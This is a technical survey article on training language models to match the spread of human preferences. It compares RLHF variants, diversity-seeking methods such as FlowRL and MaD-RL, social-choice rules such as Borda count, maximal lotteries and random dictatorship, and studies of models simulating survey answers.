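The average of −log π over the policy's answers is its entropy. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score. C₂/π also adds a fixed amount, because averaging multiplies it by π, which leaves C₂ for each possible answer. Of these three terms, only the entropy term affects which policy is best, and its weight must be exactly 1.

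Changing the weight has the same effect as changing the softmax temperature, and moves coffee's share away from 70%. Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, but developers usually set the weight by trial and error to get a higher reward, so the resulting model would match preferences only by chance.

The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to longer lists. Xiao and colleagues derive different penalties for other formulas.

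### Nonsense, and a repair

The plain version of the method failed on OPT-1.3B, producing unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344. It did much less damage to Llama-2-7B, where the perplexity was 7.15, compared with 5.48 for standard RLHF.

OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, almost all of them meaningless. Together, the meaningless replies would be more likely than a single sensible reply unless each had a score about 108 points lower than the sensible one.

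Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to replies whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold, α, and apply the usual KL penalty to the rest. They prove that matching then holds among the replies that pass. But if the threshold applies to whole replies, the theorem would cover very few of them. At most three replies can pass a threshold of 0.3, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

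To measure success, they drew pairs of replies and used KL divergence to compare the trained model's relative probabilities with the reward model's preferences. A score of 0 means a perfect match. The table shows the best result among the three thresholds they tried.

| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Restricted entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
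| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The method improved the match in every case, but large gaps remain. A model has a divergence of 1.57 if it always gives the same reply and the reward model prefers that reply only 21% of the time.

The largest relative improvement, from 1.16 to 0.68, is also less relevant to human preferences than it looks. The experiments divide the rewards by β before using them, so at β = 0.1 a 70/30 split becomes a target of 99.98/0.02. Only the rows with β = 1 test whether the language model matches the shares in the reward model.

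The Llama-2-7B run that scored 1.57 also had side effects. The average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on the more probable replies. A closer match to the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee more varied text.

### Rewordings and mistaken votes

Even a perfectly trained model can miss the 70/30 split, because softmax assigns a probability to each piece of text, and one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the model can say "tea" or "a cup of tea", both with tea's reward of 0, while coffee has only one wording. Coffee's share then falls from 70% to 54%, as it did when the menu split tea into green and black, even though people's preferences haven't changed. With ten wordings of tea, it falls to 19%.

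The KL penalty of standard RLHF doesn't have this problem. If the starting model gives coffee 50% and each of two wordings of tea 25%, the trained model at β = 1 still suggests coffee 70% of the time, because the starting model has already divided tea's share between the wordings. Replacing the KL penalty with entropy removes the starting model's bias, but also this correction. If an answer has n wordings, a developer could restore the correction by subtracting log n from the reward of each, but would need a reliable way to recognize and count the wordings.

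Annotators' mistakes can also make the reward model's shares wrong. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer coffee, 25% prefer tea, and all of them mark the wrong reply 10% of the time. They then choose coffee in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, of comparisons. A model that matches this figure suggests tea 30% of the time instead of 25%.

Annotator mistakes are worse for preference matching when everyone agrees. If all the annotators prefer the same reply but choose the other one by mistake 10% of the time, a model that matches their choices will give the reply nobody wants 10% of the time. Standard RLHF with a small KL penalty β would almost eliminate that reply, but it would also almost eliminate a reply that a minority really prefers.

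Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a labeling team may not represent the range of human preferences. Their experiments compare the trained model with the reward model, so they can't show whether the trained model also matches human preferences.

### Training for varied solutions

Newer methods also train models toward a probability distribution over answers, but they do so to keep the models' approaches varied. A maths problem may have several correct solutions, and a model that always uses the same approach may fail on problems where another would work.

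Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a model towards probabilities proportional to

π₀(y)e^(βr(y))

This is the standard RLHF optimum again, except that β now multiplies the reward, so a larger β favours high rewards more strongly. For each sampled solution, the basic method reduces the squared error

(log Z + log π(y) − βr(y) − log π₀(y))²

A small additional network learns log Z. The error is zero for every solution only when the policy equals the target. Zhu and colleagues also adjust for solution length and for sampling from a slightly older version of the model.

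PPO and GRPO are two common methods that maximize reward. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With a model of 32 billion parameters, FlowRL's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, though it did not score highest on every benchmark. A language model that judged the solutions rated FlowRL's as the most varied.

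FlowRL comes close to maximizing correctness while preserving variety among correct solutions, and does not aim to match human preference shares. Its experiments set β to 15 and rescaled the rewards within each group of solutions. If half the solutions in a group are correct, the rescaled rewards are +1 for correct solutions and −1 for wrong ones. Before the adjustment for length, the target multiplies the odds of a correct solution over a wrong one by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Correct solutions all have the same reward, so the target keeps the starting model's proportions among them. With the drinks' original scores and a neutral starting model, a β of 15 would produce tea about once in 330,000 suggestions.

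Later work casts doubt on whether learning log Z contributes to FlowRL's success. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned value with random noise, and average accuracy on the maths benchmarks was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. The network used to learn log Z also made training unstable. GFlowRL instead estimates log Z from the sampled solutions and limits the effect of outliers.

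With a model of 7 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy to 40.9%, against 32.5% for GRPO. A language model rated the variety of solutions on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GFlowRL 3.93, FlowRL 2.64 and GRPO 1.21. GFlowRL also trained stably with a model of 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed, but it beat GRPO there by only about one point (83.4% against 82.4%).

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL can still favour one kind of solution because of the direction in which it measures KL divergence. Suppose the target is 70% coffee and 30% tea, and the model always suggests coffee. The divergence is only 0.36 when averaged over the model's outputs, which never include tea. It is infinite when averaged over the target's outputs, because the model gives tea zero probability.

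Both directions have the same optimum when the model can reach the target, so the choice matters only if training falls short of it. Li and colleagues approximate the target's side by comparing the model's relative probabilities within each group of samples with a softmax of the rewards. On hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, the solutions averaged 43.9% on a quality measure, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This method, too, aims for better and more varied solutions rather than to match people's preference shares.

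### Collapse between equally good answers

Maximizing reward doesn't require a model to drop one of two equally good answers, but training can still have this effect. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. In an idealized version of training, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

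pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Suppose coffee and tea are equally good and both beat a third drink, and the model suggests coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and the third drink 20%. Coffee and tea have the same a, but coffee's p is larger, so its lead over tea grows.

Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, which they estimate from the group of samples. Training then balances when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, rather than to the exponential of its reward.

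If the rewards for the drinks are their preference shares, 0.7 and 0.3, the method matches the preferences exactly. Bradley–Terry scores would not work. With scores of 0.85 and 0, the model would always suggest coffee, and with the equivalent scores of 10.85 and 10, it would suggest coffee 52% of the time. The method needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which pairwise comparisons can't provide.

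One of their experiments resembles the problem of rewordings. An agent moves through a grid to one of two goals with equal rewards, but 35 routes lead to the first goal and seven to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up choosing the first goal almost every time. Their method, inverse probability scaling, kept the two goals about equally common because it counts how often the agent reaches each goal by any route.

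They also tested language models on problems with several valid answers and measured how many of these the models found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Explaining genetic data | 10% | 11% | 61% |

The gains are large, but these tasks reward variety among valid answers, and none tests whether a model reproduces a split in human opinion.

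If all the answers were equally good, every a would be zero and the equation would predict no change, but chance could still cause collapse. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples, with the same reward for every answer. Suppose its 70/30 split between two drinks is equally likely to become 80/20 or 60/40. The average share of coffee is still 70%, but the average entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.59. Over many rounds, these random changes tend to reduce variety. The paper proposes a KL penalty that limits changes in the proportions among correct answers while leaving the model freer to become more accurate.

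### Training to a stated mix

A developer who already knows the desired shares can train towards them directly. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, sort sampled answers into categories and reward those from categories that appear too rarely. In its simplest form, the reward for an answer is

target share − observed share of its category

Suppose the target is 70% coffee and 30% tea, and 14 of 16 sampled replies suggest coffee. Each coffee reply then gets 0.7 − 0.875, or −0.175, and each tea reply gets +0.175. "Tea" and "a cup of tea" count as the same category, so extra wordings don't change the target. Versions of the method that use other measures of distance, such as KL divergence, usually came closer to the target.

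Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write maths solutions in five human languages and programs in five programming languages. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model drifted towards Chinese on one set of maths problems, Spanish on another and Python for programs. Training with MaD-RL instead kept the languages close to an equal split. It also came close to a target that excluded two languages and divided the answers equally among the other three.

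The table below applies the methods to the drinks. The starting model is neutral, each drink has one wording, and methods that need rewards use Bradley–Terry scores of 0.85 and 0.

| Method | Target share of coffee | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | High reward, close to the starting model |
| Preference-matching RLHF | 70% | Preference shares in the reward model |
| FlowRL, β = 15 | over 99.99% | Varied correct solutions |
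| GFlowRL, β = 8 | 99.9% | Varied correct solutions |
| Inverse probability scaling | 100% | Coverage of good answers |
| MaD-RL | 70%, if the developer sets it | A stated mix of categories |

MaD-RL's control reduced typical accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training that rewarded only correctness, partly because the model was better in some languages than others. This reduction might not occur for a question of taste, where no drink is the correct answer.

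MaD-RL has more trouble with rare categories because it can't reward a category that doesn't appear among the samples. A category with a 2% share is missing from about 72% of groups of 16 samples. In some runs, a category that should have been common fell below 2%. Small minorities would be at the greatest risk, since they might be missing from most groups even at their correct share.

Kulkarni and colleagues used the same target for every prompt and did not test human preference shares. To match those shares, a developer would need to define categories of answers for every kind of question the model might receive and find out what share of people favours each category.

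## Combining people's conflicting rankings

When there are more than two answers, people have second and third choices as well as favourites, and reasonable rules for combining their rankings can produce different winners. Social choice theory studies these rules.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

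The Borda count gives a colour one point each time someone ranks it above another colour. Red wins with seven points, while blue gets six and green two. But blue is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. It beats both red and green by three votes to two.

The other two rules, random dictatorship and maximal lotteries, can choose at random. Random dictatorship picks a random person and adopts their favourite, so it chooses blue 60% of the time and red 40%. A lottery gives each colour a probability of being chosen. To compare two lotteries, we draw a colour from each and ask a random person which they prefer. A lottery is maximal if people prefer its colour at least as often as the colour from any other lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it.

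| Rule | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 60% | 0% |

### Why RLHF follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model, fitted to people who disagree, ranks answers by their Borda counts. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each score is zero. For every answer y, this gives

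Σ P(y preferred to z) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where both sums run over the other answers z. The left side is y's Borda count divided by the number of people. The right side is the total that the model predicts, which is larger for answers with higher rewards. The answer with the highest Borda count must therefore have the highest reward.

For the colours, solving these equations gives rewards of 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. It gives each colour a single reward, and red's is higher because all five people prefer red to green.

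Suppose 60% of people rank three colors blue, red, green, and 40% rank them red, green, blue. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their pairwise choices, with each pair compared equally often, gives red the highest reward, so RLHF without a KL penalty always answers "red". Preference-matching RLHF, which uses softmax at temperature 1, would answer red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. This reproduces the reward model's probabilities, but not the shares of people who rank each color first, which are 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green.

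Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With all three colours available, the model trained with RLHF gave red a probability close to 1. When they removed green, the model switched to blue, although preferences between red and blue had not changed.

Real training can depart from the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that many developers replace the annotators' separate votes with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. Training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which would put blue first. Real reward models also can't score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one answer above another even when everybody prefers the second.

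### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains directly on pairwise preferences, without reducing them to one score per answer. It treats training as a game in which two policies each produce an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its answer. Training aims to find the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff against any opponent.

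Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, this policy is a maximal lottery. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes the same policy as having a win rate of one half against any other policy. In the colour experiment, a method from this family chose blue almost every time, with or without green.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. RLHF trained on these preferences converged on green by chance during training. NLHF gave each colour about a third of the probability.

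A maximal lottery can also mix options in proportions far from people's first choices. Suppose 45% of people rank three drinks in the order coffee, tea, cocoa; 35% rank them tea, cocoa, coffee; and 20% rank them cocoa, coffee, tea. Coffee beats tea by 30 percentage points, tea beats cocoa by 60, and cocoa beats coffee by 10. The maximal lottery gives coffee 60%, tea 10% and cocoa 30%. Tea is the favourite of 35% of people but gets only 10% of the probability, because the lottery depends on the pairwise margins.

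Average satisfaction provides a good argument for NLHF. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that compares the best possible average satisfaction with the average a method achieves when each person provides one comparison. If people reliably choose the answer they value more, the worst-case ratio of the best average to the achieved one is at most about half as large for NLHF as for RLHF. No method using the same information can guarantee a much lower ratio than NLHF.

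### The jump at 50%

With only two answers, the Borda count and the maximal lottery both follow the majority. If support for coffee rises from 49% to 51%, its probability of being chosen jumps from 0% to 100%. Under random dictatorship, that probability rises from 49% to 51%.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this jump leaves almost half the population unrepresented and lets a tiny change in the data reverse the result. If 51% of people prefer coffee, a sample of 1,000 independent judgments will favour tea about a quarter of the time.

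Reversing the result lowers average satisfaction only slightly, though, because tea still suits 49 people in 100 and coffee suits 51. The objection about representation is therefore more serious.

### The case for random dictatorship

Random dictatorship matches first-choice shares exactly. Everyone has the same chance of deciding the answer, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. Adding near-duplicate options doesn't change this. If the 30% of people who prefer tea divide between green and black tea, the two teas together still get 30% of the probability.

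Nobody can gain by lying, either, because a person's vote matters only if the draw selects that person, and their best vote is then their true favourite. In 1977, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that with three or more options, random dictatorships, possibly with unequal chances for different people, are the only voting rules using chance that never reward a lie and never choose an option that everyone ranks below another.

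An example from Kim and colleagues shows how a group can exploit the Borda count. With drinks in place of their abstract options, the true rankings are:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
| 45% | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
| 25% | Cocoa | Coffee | Tea |

Coffee wins with an average of 1.3 points per person, against 1.2 for tea. If the tea drinkers falsely rank coffee last, coffee's average drops to 0.85 and tea wins. This raises tea's probability of being chosen from 0% to 100%, even though nobody's actual preferences have changed.

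Maximal lotteries are open to manipulation too. In another of their examples, a group making up a third of the population starts with no chance of getting its favourite. By misreporting its preference between the other two options, the group creates a cycle and can push its favourite's probability close to 100%.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how RLHF combines votes could influence a model through the labels and comparisons they provide. Ordinary paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but an organized group might if the model had many users.

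Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that language models already resemble a random dictatorship before preference training, because they imitate the people who wrote their training text. But people who wrote more text have more influence, so the mix of preferences in the model may not match the mix in the population.

### When everyone prefers a compromise

Random dictatorship ignores everything below a person's first choice, which can leave everyone worse off on average. Suppose two groups of equal size have different favourites but share a second choice. Everyone values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and the other group's favourite at 0. Random dictatorship gives each person their favourite half the time and the other group's favourite half the time, for an average of 0.5. Always choosing the shared second choice gives everyone 0.9.

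Fairness between the groups can't justify the lottery here, because everyone expects to do better with the compromise. The lottery would be better only if people valued the compromise at less than 0.5.

Pairwise comparisons may not show which case applies. If people always pick the answer they like more, every pair of options in this example splits 50/50, whether the compromise is worth 0.9 or 0.1. The comparisons then give neither RLHF nor NLHF a basis for favouring the compromise.

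Some randomness in people's choices can help show how strongly they feel. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these values as rewards. Each group then chooses the compromise over its own favourite 48% of the time and over the other group's favourite 71% of the time. On average, the compromise beats either favourite in 59% of comparisons, so RLHF and NLHF would both choose it. If the compromise were worth only 0.1, it would win 41% of comparisons.

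Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones. Critics object that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how much people value the bland answer, such as whether they value the compromise at 0.9 or 0.1.

### What pairwise data can reveal about shares

Even a developer who wants random dictatorship can't generally get it from standard preference data. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations, described here as towns choosing among three drinks.

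| Town | Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | One third | Coffee, tea, cocoa |
| First | One third | Tea, coffee, cocoa |
| First | One third | Cocoa, coffee, tea |
| Second | Two thirds | Coffee, tea, cocoa |
| Second | One third | Cocoa, tea, coffee |

Suppose that in each of two towns, two thirds of people prefer coffee to tea, two thirds prefer coffee to cocoa, and two thirds prefer tea to cocoa. Tea is the favourite of a third of people in the first town, but of nobody in the second. No method that uses only the pairwise shares can match people's first choices in both towns, because those shares are identical.

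The same problem affects the earlier proposal to fit a set of reward functions to the pairwise shares. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system could draw its answers from such a mixture to preserve variety, but mixtures with different first choices can fit the same data equally well.

Asking each person a second question can solve the problem in this example. If everyone compares tea with coffee and also tea with cocoa, a third of the first town picks tea both times and nobody in the second town does. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. A developer with a short menu could also ask people for their favourite, but this is harder when a language model can produce countless different replies.

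### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues' method uses the limits that pairwise data do place on first-choice shares. Everyone whose favourite is tea prefers tea to each alternative. The share of tea lovers therefore can't exceed tea's worst result against any other drink. For each option i, this gives an upper bound

uᵢ = the smallest share that prefers i to any one alternative

The policy chooses each option with probability equal to its bound uᵢ divided by the sum of all the bounds. In both towns, the bounds are 2/3 for coffee and 1/3 for each of the others, so the policy suggests coffee 50% of the time, tea 25% and cocoa 25%. These probabilities match neither town exactly, but every group gets at least three quarters of its proportional share. In the original colour example, the bounds are 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, and the policy matches the first choices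 exactly, as it also does whenever there are only two options.

In general, each group gets at least its share divided by the sum of the bounds, and a developer can calculate this guarantee from the data. The guarantee can be weak when there are many options. For example, if every pair splits 50/50, the policy chooses every option with equal probability, even though half the population might share a favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of options, so the limit is 10% with 20 options.

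The two groups with a shared second choice are one such case. The method gives each of the three options a third of the probability, which yields an average value of 0.63. This beats random dictatorship's 0.5, but only because the method cannot detect that the compromise is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of proportionality ignores lower choices, and leave including them to future work.

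The method also limits manipulation. A group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, and the limit is often tighter. In the example where tea drinkers exploited the Borda count, honest answers give tea a probability of 36%. By pretending to like coffee least, the tea drinkers can raise this to 45%, their share of the population.

### Proportional shares or the majority's choice

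No rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some positive fraction of its share. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea and 30% prefer tea to coffee, coffee is the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner must give tea a probability of 0. But the guarantee requires the rule to give tea a positive probability, because 30% of people prefer it.

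Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves between the two aims. The probability of option i becomes proportional to

uᵢe^(βuᵢ)

At β = 0, this is their original policy. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the option with the highest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. If 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer the alternative, the policy chooses coffee 70% of the time at β = 0, 78% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 5.

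The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. The win rate is the probability that a random person prefers the policy's film to one picked uniformly at random. The proportionality score is the lowest ratio, across all films, of the policy's probability of choosing a film to the share of people who ranked it first. A score of 1 means exact matching, and 0 means the policy never chooses some group's favourite.

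As β increased, the win rate rose from 0.60 to 0.78, while proportionality fell from 0.49 to 0. RLHF and NLHF had win rates of 0.78 and 0.77, both with a proportionality of 0. The policy with a proportionality of 0.49 had a much lower win rate, only 0.10 above the 0.50 expected from picking films at random.

The method was much harder to manipulate at β = 1 than RLHF or NLHF. A group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 1.2 under NLHF and 6.1 under RLHF.

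Kim and colleagues also compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO) by training a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One test used 1,000 simulated people's rankings of ten colours. Another used simple and expert replies, and a third used friendly and unfriendly replies. In both of these, 80% of the simulated population preferred one kind of reply and 20% preferred the other. Here the win rate is how often people would prefer the trained model's reply to the original model's.

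| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Proportional (β = 0) | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Simple or expert | Proportional (β = 0) | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Simple or expert | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | Proportional (β = 0) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The colour test shows the expected trade-off, but even the proportional method gave at least one colour only about 9% of its proper share. In the other tests, the formula would give exact 80/20 matching, for a proportionality of 1, but the trained models fell far short of this. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because another language model classified the replies. These results are early evidence that the method can be applied to language models, but they don't show that it makes the models match a population closely.

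### Why games have trouble matching a target

NLHF could perhaps match preference shares if its game used different payoffs. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which payoffs would work. They replace the probability that people prefer one answer to another with a function of that probability. If the payoff for losing a majority contest is lower than for a tie, and the payoff for winning one is at least as high as for a tie, the best policy always chooses the Condorcet winner.

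That rules out matching whenever preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and one answer has the highest reward, since that answer is the Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues therefore consider a wider class of payoffs. Let πᵢ be the target probability of answer i. They require that:

- when both policies give the same answer, the payoff is a fixed constant C;
- when they give different answers i and j, the payoff is a smooth function f of the ratio πᵢ/πⱼ;
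- neither C nor f depends on the target or the number of possible answers.

These conditions describe what a developer could realistically learn. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a developer who compares two answers can learn the ratio of their target probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves, which also depend on all the other answers the model could give.

Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff of this kind makes the target the only solution of the game for every possible target. If the target is the only solution, its average payoff must be the same against every answer the opponent could give. This has to stay true when a little target probability moves from one answer to another. With five or more answers, that forces f to satisfy

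f(x) + xf′(x) = constant

The solutions have the form f(x) = a/x + b. With n possible answers, the target's average payoff against answer j is then

b + (C + (n − 1)a − b)πⱼ

For this to be the same for every j, the bracket must be zero, so b = C + (n − 1)a. But a, b and C can't depend on n, so this equation can hold for different numbers of answers only if a = 0. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is a solution and the game gives no reason to choose the target.

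If the developer knows the number of answers, matching becomes possible. One payoff that Shi and colleagues give is −πⱼ/πᵢ when the answers differ and n − 1 when they are the same. For a 70/30 target with two drinks, the payoffs are:

| | Opponent says coffee | Opponent says tea |
|---|---|---|
| Policy says coffee | 1 | −0.43 |
| Policy says tea | −2.33 | 1 |

Answering "coffee" 70% of the time gives an average payoff of 0 whichever drink the opponent chooses. With any other mix, the opponent can make the average negative, so 70/30 is the best policy. With three drinks, the payoff for giving the same answer would have to rise from 1 to 2.

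This could work for a fixed menu, but it is impractical for free text, where the number of possible replies is enormous and usually unknown. The theorem also doesn't settle whether a continuous but non-smooth payoff could work, or what happens when the game penalizes moving away from the starting model. Shi and colleagues think such a penalty may be crucial, because preference-matching RLHF reaches its target by changing the penalty instead of the reward.

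## Matching tested on language models, and alternatives to a lottery

Drawing one answer in proportion to people's preferences is one of several ways a model can respond to disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, which a single reply can do. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large groups of people would agree with it. Steerable pluralism means adapting faithfully to a stated view, value or group. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it, which is matching.

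The right choice depends on the task:

| Task | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Simulate one resident's answer to a survey about drinks | Coffee 70% of the time, tea 30% |
| Describe what residents like to drink | Most prefer coffee, but about three in ten prefer tea |
| Suggest a drink to someone who prefers tea | Tea |
| Say which drink usually has more caffeine | Coffee, whatever people believe |

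Only the survey simulation calls for a lottery. If a maximizing model simulated 1,000 residents, all of them would choose coffee. On the caffeine question, a matching model would make a common mistake as often as people do. Sorensen and colleagues also advise against random variation where a developer needs tight control, as in customer support.

### Stating the shares and answering in proportion

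A model can describe a split in opinion fairly accurately and still give answers that don't reproduce it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 59 economics questions from a US opinion survey. In one task, a model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. In the other, it answered many times as an individual respondent, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's options.

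They measured errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For a 70/30 split in favor of coffee, always answering "coffee" gives a distance of 0.3, and answering it half the time gives 0.2.

| Model | Error when stating shares | Error when answering as respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, trained as an assistant | 0.185 | 0.427 |
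| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |

When the assistant version of Olmo stated the shares, it beat the error of 0.271 that comes from giving every option an equal share, but it did much worse than that when it answered as respondents. Its answers varied too little, even at a temperature of 1.5. It also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base model shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

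These results suggest that when the options are fixed, a developer could ask the model for a percentage for each option and have an ordinary random number generator pick the answer. The error would then come from the stated percentages, not from the model's lack of variety.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 older models on 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic games. On its scale, predicting an equal share for every answer scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Claude Opus 4.6's result above would be about 48 on the same scale, though the questions were different. Larger models generally did better. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened their predictions where opinion was divided, which is where matching and maximizing differ most.

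### Three measurements of one model

Researchers can measure a model's distribution over answers in three ways, and the results can disagree.

- **Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B" and so on as the next token. They can change with the order of the options.
- **Sampled answers** are the replies the model gives when someone asks repeatedly. For one-letter answers at temperature 1, their long-run frequencies equal the token probabilities. At a temperature of 0.2, a 70/30 split becomes about 99/1. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer can change the frequencies too.
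- **Stated percentages** are text that the model writes about a population. Nothing forces a model that writes "70% coffee" to answer "coffee" 70% of the time.

According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared all three and found that stated percentages came closest to human answers. But users receive the model's answers, not its percentages. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three models to represent the people of different countries on questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability.

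The stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the token probabilities. Part of this advantage may come from cautious guessing, because the stated percentages were more even than people's answers. When no country was specified, one model's percentages matched answers from Mongolia better than those from almost any of the other 65 countries and regions, although the model had seen hardly any Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia was split nearly evenly, so a nearly even guess scored well.

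Liu and colleagues propose averaging the two distributions, with weights that keep the model's likeliest answer ranked first. Across six models, the average described the model's behaviour better, raising agreement with that answer from 72% to 96% of questions, but it described people's opinions slightly worse, with the distance from human opinion rising from 0.288 to 0.338. To find out whether a deployed system matches preferences, a developer has to count the answers it gives at its users' settings.

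### What a low average error can hide

Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee, 20% tea and 10% cocoa, and a model suggests coffee 70% of the time, tea 30% and cocoa never. Its total variation distance from their preferences is 0.1. A model that suggests coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and cocoa 10% has the same distance, but it sometimes suggests what the cocoa drinkers want. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the same shares in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* to argue that researchers should report missing answers separately from the overall distance.

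Errors can cancel between groups. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer coffee. If a model reverses the two figures, its overall share for coffee is still correct at 50%, but the distance between its prediction and each group's actual preferences is 0.6.

How closely a model appears to match people also depends on the measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with people in security surveys. Most models looked close to the human answers on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure based on KL divergence, but far from them on chi-square distance.

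In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict 340 Americans' answers about vaccines from six facts about each person, such as age and party. In the survey, 26% of the people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted this answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% of people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. Gemini's average answer was nevertheless only 0.05 points too high on a five-point scale.

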